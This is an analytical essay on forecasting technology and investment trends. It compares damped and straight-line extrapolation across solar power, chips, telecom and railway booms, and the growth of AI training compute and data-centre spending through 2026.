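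None of the six formulas damps a trend as time passes, but Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly if production stops growing. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. If yearly production then stays at its latest level, the next 20% cut takes 3.4 years, the one after that 6.8 years and the third almost 14. Moore's law would still predict a 20% cut every two years.

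The hindcasts could not show which law holds when production stalls, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the two laws are mathematically equivalent under exponential growth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The Second World War is a better test, since military orders raised production for reasons unrelated to falling costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of that period, which found that extra demand lowered prices but that a plain exponential trend predicted about as well as Wright's law.

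### How the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecaster should trust such trends. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead, so it is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Its expected squared error h years ahead is:

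K² × (h + h²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the shocks, which add up over h years. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. That error repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to h, and the term grows in proportion to h².

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. Using only five past changes at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, because a shock in one direction tended to bring another in the same direction. They adjusted the formula for this and applied it to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year with a K of 0.15. The typical error (one standard deviation) comes to:

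| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 changes | Drift estimated from 33 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 2.1 |
| 20 | factor of 7.1 | factor of 3.2 |

Over 20 years, the trend lowers the price by a factor of about seven. The typical error of a forecast based on only five changes is therefore as large as the predicted decline.

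Farmer and Lafond did not test a damped forecast either. But if technological progress generally faded, their undamped forecasts would have been too optimistic on average. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had long enough records to check. This suggests a φ close to 1 for about a decade on the logarithmic scale, and perhaps some damping later. Accuracy kept improving as they used more history, up to the 16 years they could test properly, so the long-run average was a better guide than the recent trend. The fixed drift that did best on the telephone data also extends the long-run average, but on the ordinary scale.

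Extrapolating past trends has sometimes underestimated progress in energy technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert forecasts with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

Some costs approach a floor, usually because one component is not getting cheaper. Suppose half of a cost falls by 10% a year and the other half stays fixed. The total falls by 5% in the first year but by only about 2.6% a year after a decade, much like a damped trend. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* forecasts that the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour because the costs other than the turbine show no long-term decline. Someone who knows the components can forecast the slowdown without guessing the damping parameter φ.

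### Moore's law and the effort behind it

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, partly because the industry planned for it. In the 1990s American chipmakers began publishing roadmaps that set technical targets up to 15 years ahead. A company making lithography machines could then invest in the next generation, expecting chipmakers and materials suppliers to be ready for it at the same time. An international version of the roadmap continued until 2016.

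The industry also had to keep increasing its research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) describe growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, as reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). To keep density growing at the same rate, the industry had to expand research by about 7% a year, doubling it every ten years. At today's productivity, a research effort as large as that of the early 1970s would increase density by about 2% a year instead of 41%.

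Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline. Chips had become about 32 million times denser over 25 doublings, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling needed about 25 times as many researchers. On this view, exponential growth should not be the default expectation. Both readings imply that the smooth curve depended on steadily rising effort.

Moore's law is therefore a good precedent for a trend that investment sustains, but a poor one for the growth rate of AI investment. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. That is growth of about 7% a year, which an industry can keep up for a very long time if it starts small. The cost of training leading AI models has been growing 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies it by 18 in about two years and four months.

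### Solar forecasts that were too flat, and one that was too steep

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasts being too cautious. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly outlook with a scenario based on existing and announced policies. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, successive editions held yearly installations constant at the latest level, so each projected a flat line from a higher starting point as installations grew. The 2018 edition even projected that yearly installations would fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

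Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth (PV Tech, *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*), so the IEA's focus on existing policies cannot fully explain its low forecasts.

| Forecaster and date | Projected yearly additions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW in 2021 | BloombergNEF later raised its range for 2021 to 160–209 GW |
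| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | No more than 120–125 GW a year through 2024 | About 590 GW in 2024 |

pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports the IEA's figure of 605 GW. The 2024 figure follows from pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which uses a higher count from the trade association SolarPower Europe.

Forecasting flat yearly installations is the same as setting φ to 0, which removes the growth trend entirely. The IEA's record is therefore strong evidence against ignoring a trend, but weaker evidence against damping it moderately.

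An undamped forecast of solar energy, by contrast, was much too high. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at that rate. They presented this as an extrapolation without error estimates, and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Their trend implied a share of about 11% by 2025, but the actual share was about 3%, judging from the IEA's figure that solar supplied just over 8% of electricity and Farmer and Lafond's estimate that electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use.

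Damping the same trend on the logarithmic scale, with total energy use growing by 2.6% a year as they assumed, gives:

| Forecast for 2025 from data up to 2013 | Solar share of world energy |
|---|---|
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | 11% |
| φ = 0.98 | 6.8% |
| φ = 0.95 | 3.6% |
| φ = 0.9 | 1.6% |
| φ = 0.8 | 0.6% |
| No growth in solar output | 0.16% |
| Actual | about 3% |

Moderate damping would have worked well, but we know only in hindsight that φ = 0.95 was the right amount. The forecast varies more than tenfold across the range of φ that forecasters normally use.

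Yearly solar installations have now stopped growing, at least for a while. By SolarPower Europe's count, growth slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025*, the association expects installations to fall 8% in 2026, to 612 GW, the first decline in over 20 years. Extending the average growth of 2023 and 2024 on the logarithmic scale would have given a forecast of about 1,450 GW for 2026.

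The main cause is that China replaced fixed prices for solar power with competitive auctions in June 2025. Developers hurried to finish projects under the old terms. Carbon Brief's *Chart* puts China's additions at 93 GW in May 2025 and 14 GW in June. Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, reports that additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier. The rush exaggerates the drop because it moved some installations into the first half of 2025. But the auctions also made projects less profitable, and the IEA expects China's yearly renewable additions in 2031 to still be 13% below their 2025 level.

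The IEA's latest forecast of annual solar installations is again almost flat. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives a total of 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year. The agency's record gives reason to suspect that this is too low, but this time installations have fallen. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, but will be wrong every year until growth stops.

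### What weak persistence meant for China

National economic growth is the standard example of regression to the mean. Pritchett and Summers found practically no correlation (−0.02) between countries' growth in the 1970s and in the 2000s. If a country's growth rate follows the simple regression model, the typical coefficient of 0.3 between adjacent decades corresponds to a yearly ρ of about 0.8, so roughly a third of any unusual growth would remain after five years.

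They applied their estimates to China and India in 2013. If both countries had kept growing at their recent rates, their combined output would have risen by $56 trillion in 20 years. With ordinary regression to the mean, the gain would have been $42 trillion smaller. For China, one of their models predicted that income per person would grow 5.0% a year in 2013–2023, while extending the straight line on a logarithmic scale gave 9.7%. China's official figures put actual growth between 5.5% and 6%, so the model's forecast was too low but much closer than the extrapolation.

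Pritchett and Summers also conclude that good institutions and openness to trade probably raise a country's level of income rather than its long-run growth rate. These features change slowly, so if they produced permanently fast growth, growth rates would persist, but growth rates don't persist. A country would therefore have to keep improving its institutions and openness to keep growing fast, just as the chip industry had to keep adding researchers.

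National income is an imperfect comparison for a single technology, though, because it combines thousands of industries. Rapid growth in a poor country also often comes from adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, which becomes harder as the country catches up.

### Telecommunications around 2000

American telecommunications companies roughly doubled their yearly capital spending between 1996 and 2000, to nearly $120 billion, then cut it to a little under $60 billion by 2003. Many had built their networks on the widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be nearly 13-fold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated at the time that traffic was only about doubling each year. That growth continued after the crash but was too slow to fill the new networks. In 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the capacity of the fibre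 they had laid.

Damping would have helped little. For a forecaster in 2000 who took the previous four years' growth as the trend, the forecasts for 2003 would have been:

| Method | Forecast for 2003 |
|---|---|
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | about $200 billion |
| Damped, logarithmic scale, φ = 0.9 | about $180 billion |
| No change | about $120 billion |
| Actual | just under $60 billion |

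When the damping parameter φ is between 0 and 1, a damped forecast of a rising series can slow or level off but never fall, so it cannot predict that spending will halve. For a planner worried about such a crash, assigning it a separate probability matters more than the choice of φ.

Many of the networks' owners failed, including two of the largest builders, WorldCom and Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002. But the fibre stayed in the ground, and other companies could use it cheaply. A forecast that extended past growth would have done well for internet traffic in the same years that it would have failed for investment.

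### The British railway boom

British railway investment followed a similar course on a larger scale. It reached roughly £45 million in 1847, about 7% of national income, and fell to around £10 million a year by the early 1850s. Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorised during the boom.

The railways kept expanding while investors lost money. The network grew from about 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to about 6,600 at the end of 1850, and passenger journeys rose from about 34 million to 73 million a year. The network could grow even as spending fell, and a stock of AI chips can also grow while spending on chips falls.

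This effect would protect AI computing capacity less, because companies replace AI chips after several years, while rails and fibre last for decades. If spending fell far enough, companies would retire more than they bought and the stock would shrink.

### Trends that people remember

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so it is a biased sample of exponential trends. Suppose 1,000 technologies begin growing rapidly, and each trend has a 90% chance of surviving any given year. After 40 years, about 15 will still be growing. A historian who studied only those 15 would find no breaks in 600 technology-years, even though about a tenth of the surviving trends ended each year.

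A long record can still be informative if some trends are more durable than others. If half of the 1,000 trends had a 99% chance of surviving each year and the other half had a 90% chance, about 342 would last 40 years, and about 335 of those would be from the durable half. It would then be reasonable to expect an old trend to continue. But the survivors would be little help in judging a trend in its fifth year, when both kinds are still common.

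Farmer and Lafond's collection includes much more than famous successes, but it leaves out failures. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, crude oil and sugar. They chose these using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The cost of nuclear electricity rose in their data, and American forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Leaving out such cases makes trend extrapolation look more successful on average than it would have been at the time.

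The sample also contains few trends as fast as those in AI. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, whose costs mostly fell by 2% to 12% a year. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the industry's costs. Only five technologies, DNA sequencing and four in electronics, improved by more than 30% a year. Faster trends were less regular. On the logarithmic scale, a technology improving by 0.1 a year typically had a K of about 0.10, and one improving by 0.5 had a K of about 0.40.

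### Unit costs, size and finance

Falling unit costs help explain why growth lasted so long in chips and solar power. When a product gets cheaper each year, a fixed budget buys more of it. But lower prices don't guarantee rising investment. If a 10% price cut increases the quantity sold by only 5%, total spending falls. Telecommunications companies ran into this problem when better equipment let each existing fibre carry far more data, which reduced the need to lay new ones. Cheaper AI computing will support further growth in spending only if customers increase their use by enough to more than offset the lower price.

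Spending on a technology can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, but the railway and telecommunications booms don't establish a clear limit. Railway investment peaked at about 7% of Britain's national income, while American telecommunications investment peaked at just over 1% of the country's output. If spending on AI chips and data centres reaches $1 trillion in 2027, it will be about 1% of world output. Investment can grow well above that share, as it did in railways, but it can also collapse near it, as it did in telecommunications.

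How long growth lasts may depend more on the source of the money than on the amount. Chipmakers could pay for much of their research by selling earlier chips, so they had to find customers for each generation before they could afford the next. Railway and telecommunications companies raised large sums before they had the customers to justify them, and depended on investors staying confident. In many countries, solar developers had contracts with guaranteed prices, which made borrowing easy until governments changed the terms.

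Spending can also keep rising after investors lose confidence. Buyers of railway shares paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Share prices peaked in 1845, but investment rose for two more years as the instalments came due. A forecaster in 1846 who looked only at past investment would have seen uninterrupted growth, even though falling share prices already gave reason to doubt that it would last.

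## The record of AI computing power and spending

AI investment has not yet crashed as investment in railways and telecommunications did, but the best-known growth trend in AI computing has already broken once, around the time of its publication.

### The 2018 estimate and what followed

In May 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated how much compute had been used to train well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, which classified images, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, whereas between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

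OpenAI thought the trend could well continue for several more years. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, researchers were finding ways to use more chips at once, and the hardware behind the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars. OpenAI also warned that cost would eventually limit the trend. Two months later, Carey (2018) called the growth rate astoundingly fast in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and argued that it could not last many years, because spending would have to grow too much faster than the economy.

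OpenAI's trend ended sooner than that. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) reported that the computing power used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That run would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million.

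Damping would have reduced the error in the 2018 forecast a great deal. If AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, as the 2021 note implies, the growth of the largest run from late 2017 compares with the forecasts as follows:

| Forecast, starting from tenfold yearly growth | Growth after 3 years | Growth after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 275× | 16,500× |
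| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 90× | 890× |
| Actual | about 1.5× | about 250× |

After six years, the straight-line forecast was too high by a factor of 4,000, and the forecast with φ = 0.8 was too high by a factor of less than four. But the largest run barely grew for three years and then grew more than fivefold a year for the next three, rather than slowing gradually. Compute rose about 170-fold in those last three years, to late 2023, while extending the 2017–2020 trend without damping would have predicted a rise of about 50%.

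The AlphaGo systems explain much of this odd path. DeepMind used far more compute on them than was usual at the time, mostly to simulate games. They made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, which illustrates the first reason for damping given earlier, that a measured trend can be partly luck.

### Fivefold growth since 2020

In 2024 Epoch AI tried to measure the trend without relying on a few record-holders. It used every model that was among the ten largest at its release, except the two largest AlphaGo systems. It still found strong evidence that growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, though the slowdown could have begun at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. Including those two systems lowered the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year.

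Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments used far less compute than researchers could easily have obtained, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10²² FLOP. Language models followed a similar pattern a little later. Their compute grew very fast until about mid-2020, when the largest ones caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, and then grew roughly fivefold a year. In both cases, growth slowed once developers had used up the room for easy increases, but it remained very fast.

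Epoch AI checked its estimate by extending fourfold and fivefold growth from GPT-3 and comparing the results with two later models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models fell close to the lines, but Epoch AI had used data on them to estimate the growth rates. The growth rates up to June 2020 make a fairer test. They were 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. The forecasts, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been:

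| Forecast from GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 3.2× a year | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Straight line, 6.9× a year | 7 | 26 |
| Damped from 6.9× a year, φ = 0.9 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 | 5 |

The damped forecast is by far the most accurate of the three, but this is only one starting point, and the AlphaGo systems may have inflated the 6.9-fold rate. A forecast that averaged the two growth rates would also have done well.

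Since then there has been much less evidence. Epoch AI still puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020, but it has limited data on the leading companies' closed models after early 2025. A line fitted to six years of data would hardly move if growth had changed recently. If growth had dropped from fivefold to threefold at the start of 2025, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would be about a third of the size the trend implies, and nobody outside the companies could be sure. Chips, power and spending are easier to observe, so most of the recent evidence comes from them.

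### The parts of the trend

The 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs comes partly from longer runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives about 2.5-fold yearly growth in spending on the chips in use at any one time.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of the total, logarithmic scale | What would end it |
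|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips in use at one time | about 2.5× | 55% | Budgets that stop rising |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 24% | Slower progress in chip design |
| Run length | 1.4× | 20% | A best length of about nine months |

Epoch AI attributes a larger share, about a third of the growth since 2018, to run length. Whatever its exact share, this is the part whose end is easiest to predict. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, as Epoch AI assumed, the value of the run is proportional to:

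L ÷ 4.05^L

This is largest when the run length L is 1 ÷ ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs could go somewhat longer with little loss, since a 12-month run is only about 6% worse than one of 8.6 months. But if run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from about fivefold to about 3.7-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

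Chip performance per dollar looks the most durable of the three trends, given how long other technologies' costs have kept falling, but its improvement is uneven. By Epoch AI's measure, it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who used only one of these periods would have badly misjudged the trend.

A developer can also give a larger share of its chips to its biggest training run. OpenAI has room to do this because most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But developers also need chips to serve users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

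### Chips and capital spending

Chip sales show the clearest slowing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. A forecast made at the end of 2023 that extended sixfold annual growth for two years would have put quarterly sales at 36 times their level at the time. Damping the trend on the logarithmic scale with φ = 0.9 would have lowered the forecast to 21 times, and the actual figure was about six. The growth rate fell in one step and then held steady, much as it had for the largest training runs.

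The later rate matches the growth in spending, adjusted for improvements in performance per dollar. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have been raising their capital expenditure (capex) by about 70% a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.5-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar gives growth in computing power of about 2.5-fold a year.

So far capex shows no sign of slowing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. The companies' guidance for 2026 is $720–740 billion, which implies average growth of about 71% a year from 2024 to 2026.

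Growth in capex somewhat overstates growth in physical capacity, because some of the extra money pays for higher prices. Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, notes that demand from data centres has sharply raised the prices of memory and processing power.

The world's stock of AI chips will probably grow more slowly even if growth in chip sales doesn't slow. The stock tripled in 2025. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold and no chips wear out, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth will then approach the 2.5-fold rate of the additions.

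### OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years. At the end of 2023 its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW). A year later they drew 0.6 GW, and by the end of 2025 they drew 1.9 GW. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that the company published these figures alongside its revenue, which also rose about tenfold. It adds that OpenAI's finance chief believed more compute would have increased revenue further.

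Capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, or 3.08-fold a year. Extending that on the logarithmic scale gives 1.9 × 9.5, or about 18 GW, at the end of 2027. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it expected less. Quartz (2026) reports a forecast in the "low-double-digit range", which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW at the end of 2027. The damping parameter that would produce this figure solves:

1.9 × 3.08^(φ + φ²) = 12

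The answer is about 0.87, well within the range that forecasters normally use.

| Forecast | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, logarithmic scale | 5.9 GW | 18 GW |
| Damped, logarithmic scale, φ = 0.87 | 5.1 GW | 12 GW |
| Straight line, ordinary scale | 3.2 GW | 4.5 GW |

The first two forecasts barely differ for 2026, and both fit some outside analysts' expectation that OpenAI will have 5–6 GW at the end of the year. Damping therefore matters little one year ahead, but by the second year it changes the forecast by half. The choice of scale has a larger effect than damping in either year.

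These numbers are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for rounding of up to 0.05 GW in each direction, which is a quarter of the starting figure of 0.2 GW. If the true growth was from 0.25 to 1.85 GW, the straight line reaches only 14 GW in 2027, and a 12 GW plan implies a φ of 0.96. If it was from 0.15 to 1.95 GW, the line reaches 25 GW and φ is 0.79. The company's wording is also loose enough to fit a plan of 10 GW, which would imply a φ of 0.81, or 13 GW, which would imply 0.90.

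Electrical power also grows at a different rate from computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's capacity into the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. These figures imply 4.5-fold growth in 2025. Epoch AI's other estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bills, is nearly the same for 2025 but higher for 2024, which lowers growth in 2025 to about 3.2-fold.

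OpenAI had contracts for much of the planned capacity by the spring. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the company had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States, which it had aimed to do by 2029. A contract does not guarantee a working data centre, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* lists projects that OpenAI had meanwhile abandoned or paused: an expansion in Texas, a site in Norway and another in Britain.

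Less is known about the plans of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI estimated in the same April memo that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW a year later, according to Kim. The outside forecasts of 5–6 GW for 2026 apply to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors of its lead, so its estimate deserves less weight.

### The limit set by the laboratories' share

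OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry only until they use most of the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. Other cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller AI companies used the rest.

How soon they reach that point depends heavily on who else is growing. If 80% is taken as the practical maximum and the five developers start at 45%, the limit arrives as follows:

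| Group growing 4× a year | Share at end of 2025 | If world compute grows 3× a year | If it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | late 2030 | late 2028 |
| Five largest developers | 45% | end of 2027 | early 2027 |

It is unlikely that every developer will grow fourfold, so the lower row is an early extreme. But it shows that even if two companies have room to expand, all five may not.

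AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, used the same reasoning. It projected that world compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. In 2025 the world's stock tripled and OpenAI's compute grew at least as fast as the forecast for the leader, so supply constrained growth less than expected.

Reaching the limit would slow the laboratories' growth to the industry's rate. Growth in training compute would probably slow in steps. It is now about fivefold a year, and would be about 3.7-fold if training runs stopped getting longer. If the laboratories' spending then rose no faster than hyperscaler capex, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold. If spending stopped rising altogether, better chips alone would give about 1.5-fold. A forecaster could reasonably damp towards any of the last three rates, depending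 on the horizon, but hardly towards no growth.

### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

In a 2022 projection of training compute, Epoch AI assumed that growth would slow from the trend of the time, a doubling every six months, to the older pace of a doubling about every 20 months. Its reason was the same as Carey's, that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Epoch AI treated the date of the slowdown as uncertain, giving a 75% weight to a scenario centred on 8 years after 2022, 20% to one centred on 12 years and 5% to one centred on 18.

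The change is gradual in each scenario. The growth rate is a weighted geometric average of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast one is:

w = exp(−(years since 2022)² ÷ (2 × D²))

D is the number of years until the reversion date. With fourfold growth a year as the fast rate and 1.5-fold as the slow one, the formula gives roughly:

| Years to reversion (D) | Growth in 2022 | 2026 | 2030 | 2038 |
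|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0× | 3.3× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| 12 | 4.0× | 3.7× | 3.0× | 2.0× |
| 18 | 4.0× | 3.8× | 3.5× | 2.5× |

This differs from an ordinary damped trend in two useful ways. The growth rate falls towards a positive value rather than zero, and it falls slowly at first and faster later, whereas a constant φ cuts the growth rate most in the first year.

The projection has been too low so far. Its median for the largest run in 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Gemini Ultra had already used about 5 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, and four- to fivefold growth from there gives 2–3 × 10²⁶ by the start of 2025. The projection was too low because it assumed a slightly slower trend than the real one. Damping was not the cause, since the formula had hardly begun to slow growth by then.

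The 2022 projection's median for 2030 was about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would give about 3 × 10³⁰, or 60 times more. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip production could support a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Chip supply alone would therefore allow about 4.4-fold growth a year since GPT-3, close to the fivefold trend. The 2022 projection is lower because it assumed that money would run short before chips did.

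### Plans that already include a slowdown

OpenAI's planned 12 GW is not the only plan that falls below the trend. The company also aims for 30 GW by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays a Financial Times report that it expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. For the hyperscalers, Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, quotes forecasts collected by the European Central Bank that total capex could reach about $5.5 trillion by 2030. The table shows what damping each figure implies, if the last one covers the same four companies from 2026 on:

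| Plan or forecast | Straight line, logarithmic scale | Planned or forecast | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity, end of 2027 | 18 GW | 12 GW | 0.87 |
| OpenAI's capacity, 2030 | about 530 GW | 30 GW | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's spending, 2026–2030 | about $6.5 trillion | $856 billion | 0.66 |
| Four hyperscalers' capex, 2026–2030 | about $14 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 0.56 |

If the trend continued in a straight line to 2030, one company would use slightly more power than the entire United States uses on average today. Nobody paying for the data centres expects that. Like the people who would damp the trend, the companies with the most to gain from the boom expect growth in spending to slow.

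The companies' plans are a poor guide to when spending will slow, because the companies keep raising them. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The July figure was 43% higher, although Stan cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. The four hyperscalers' spending guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to over $720 billion in July. A plan for 2030 may mostly reflect how far ahead a company is willing to commit.

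The guidance for 2027 is only qualitative so far. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, which would be 37% more than in 2026, about half the recent growth rate. A damped forecast with φ = 0.9 would be almost $1.2 trillion.

### Financing and the autumn sell-off

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for data centres out of their own profits. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in June that it would sell $80 billion of new shares.

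AI developers rely on outside money even more, and much of it comes from their suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in February, including $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, which sell OpenAI chips and cloud capacity. Partners also finance many of OpenAI's data centres. Stan notes that this let OpenAI raise its compute plan while lowering its forecast of the cash it will burn by 2030 from $305 billion to $278 billion.

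This money became more expensive to raise in the autumn. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October after disappointing results, the worst day in its history. A fall of that size means a company must issue about 15% more shares to raise the same sum.

The whole sector fell a week later, after candidates who favoured limits on data centres did well in the American midterm elections on 3 November. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes investors' fear that the building boom would end early. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that an index of chip makers fell by as much as 11.2%, and that the cost of insuring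 the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record. Two weeks later the Nasdaq index lost 10% in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Croucher attributes this mainly to doubts about financing, with interest rates high and still rising. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, but a scandal around its chief executive hurt its shares.

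Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity America is due to add in 2028. If additions would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold that year, losing that entire 30% would cut their growth to 1.75-fold. That is a large reduction for one year, about the same as one step of damping with φ = 0.6.

Existing commitments will keep spending high for a while. At the end of September, Google alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations, over five times its capex for 2026. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but it said that demand still exceeded supply.

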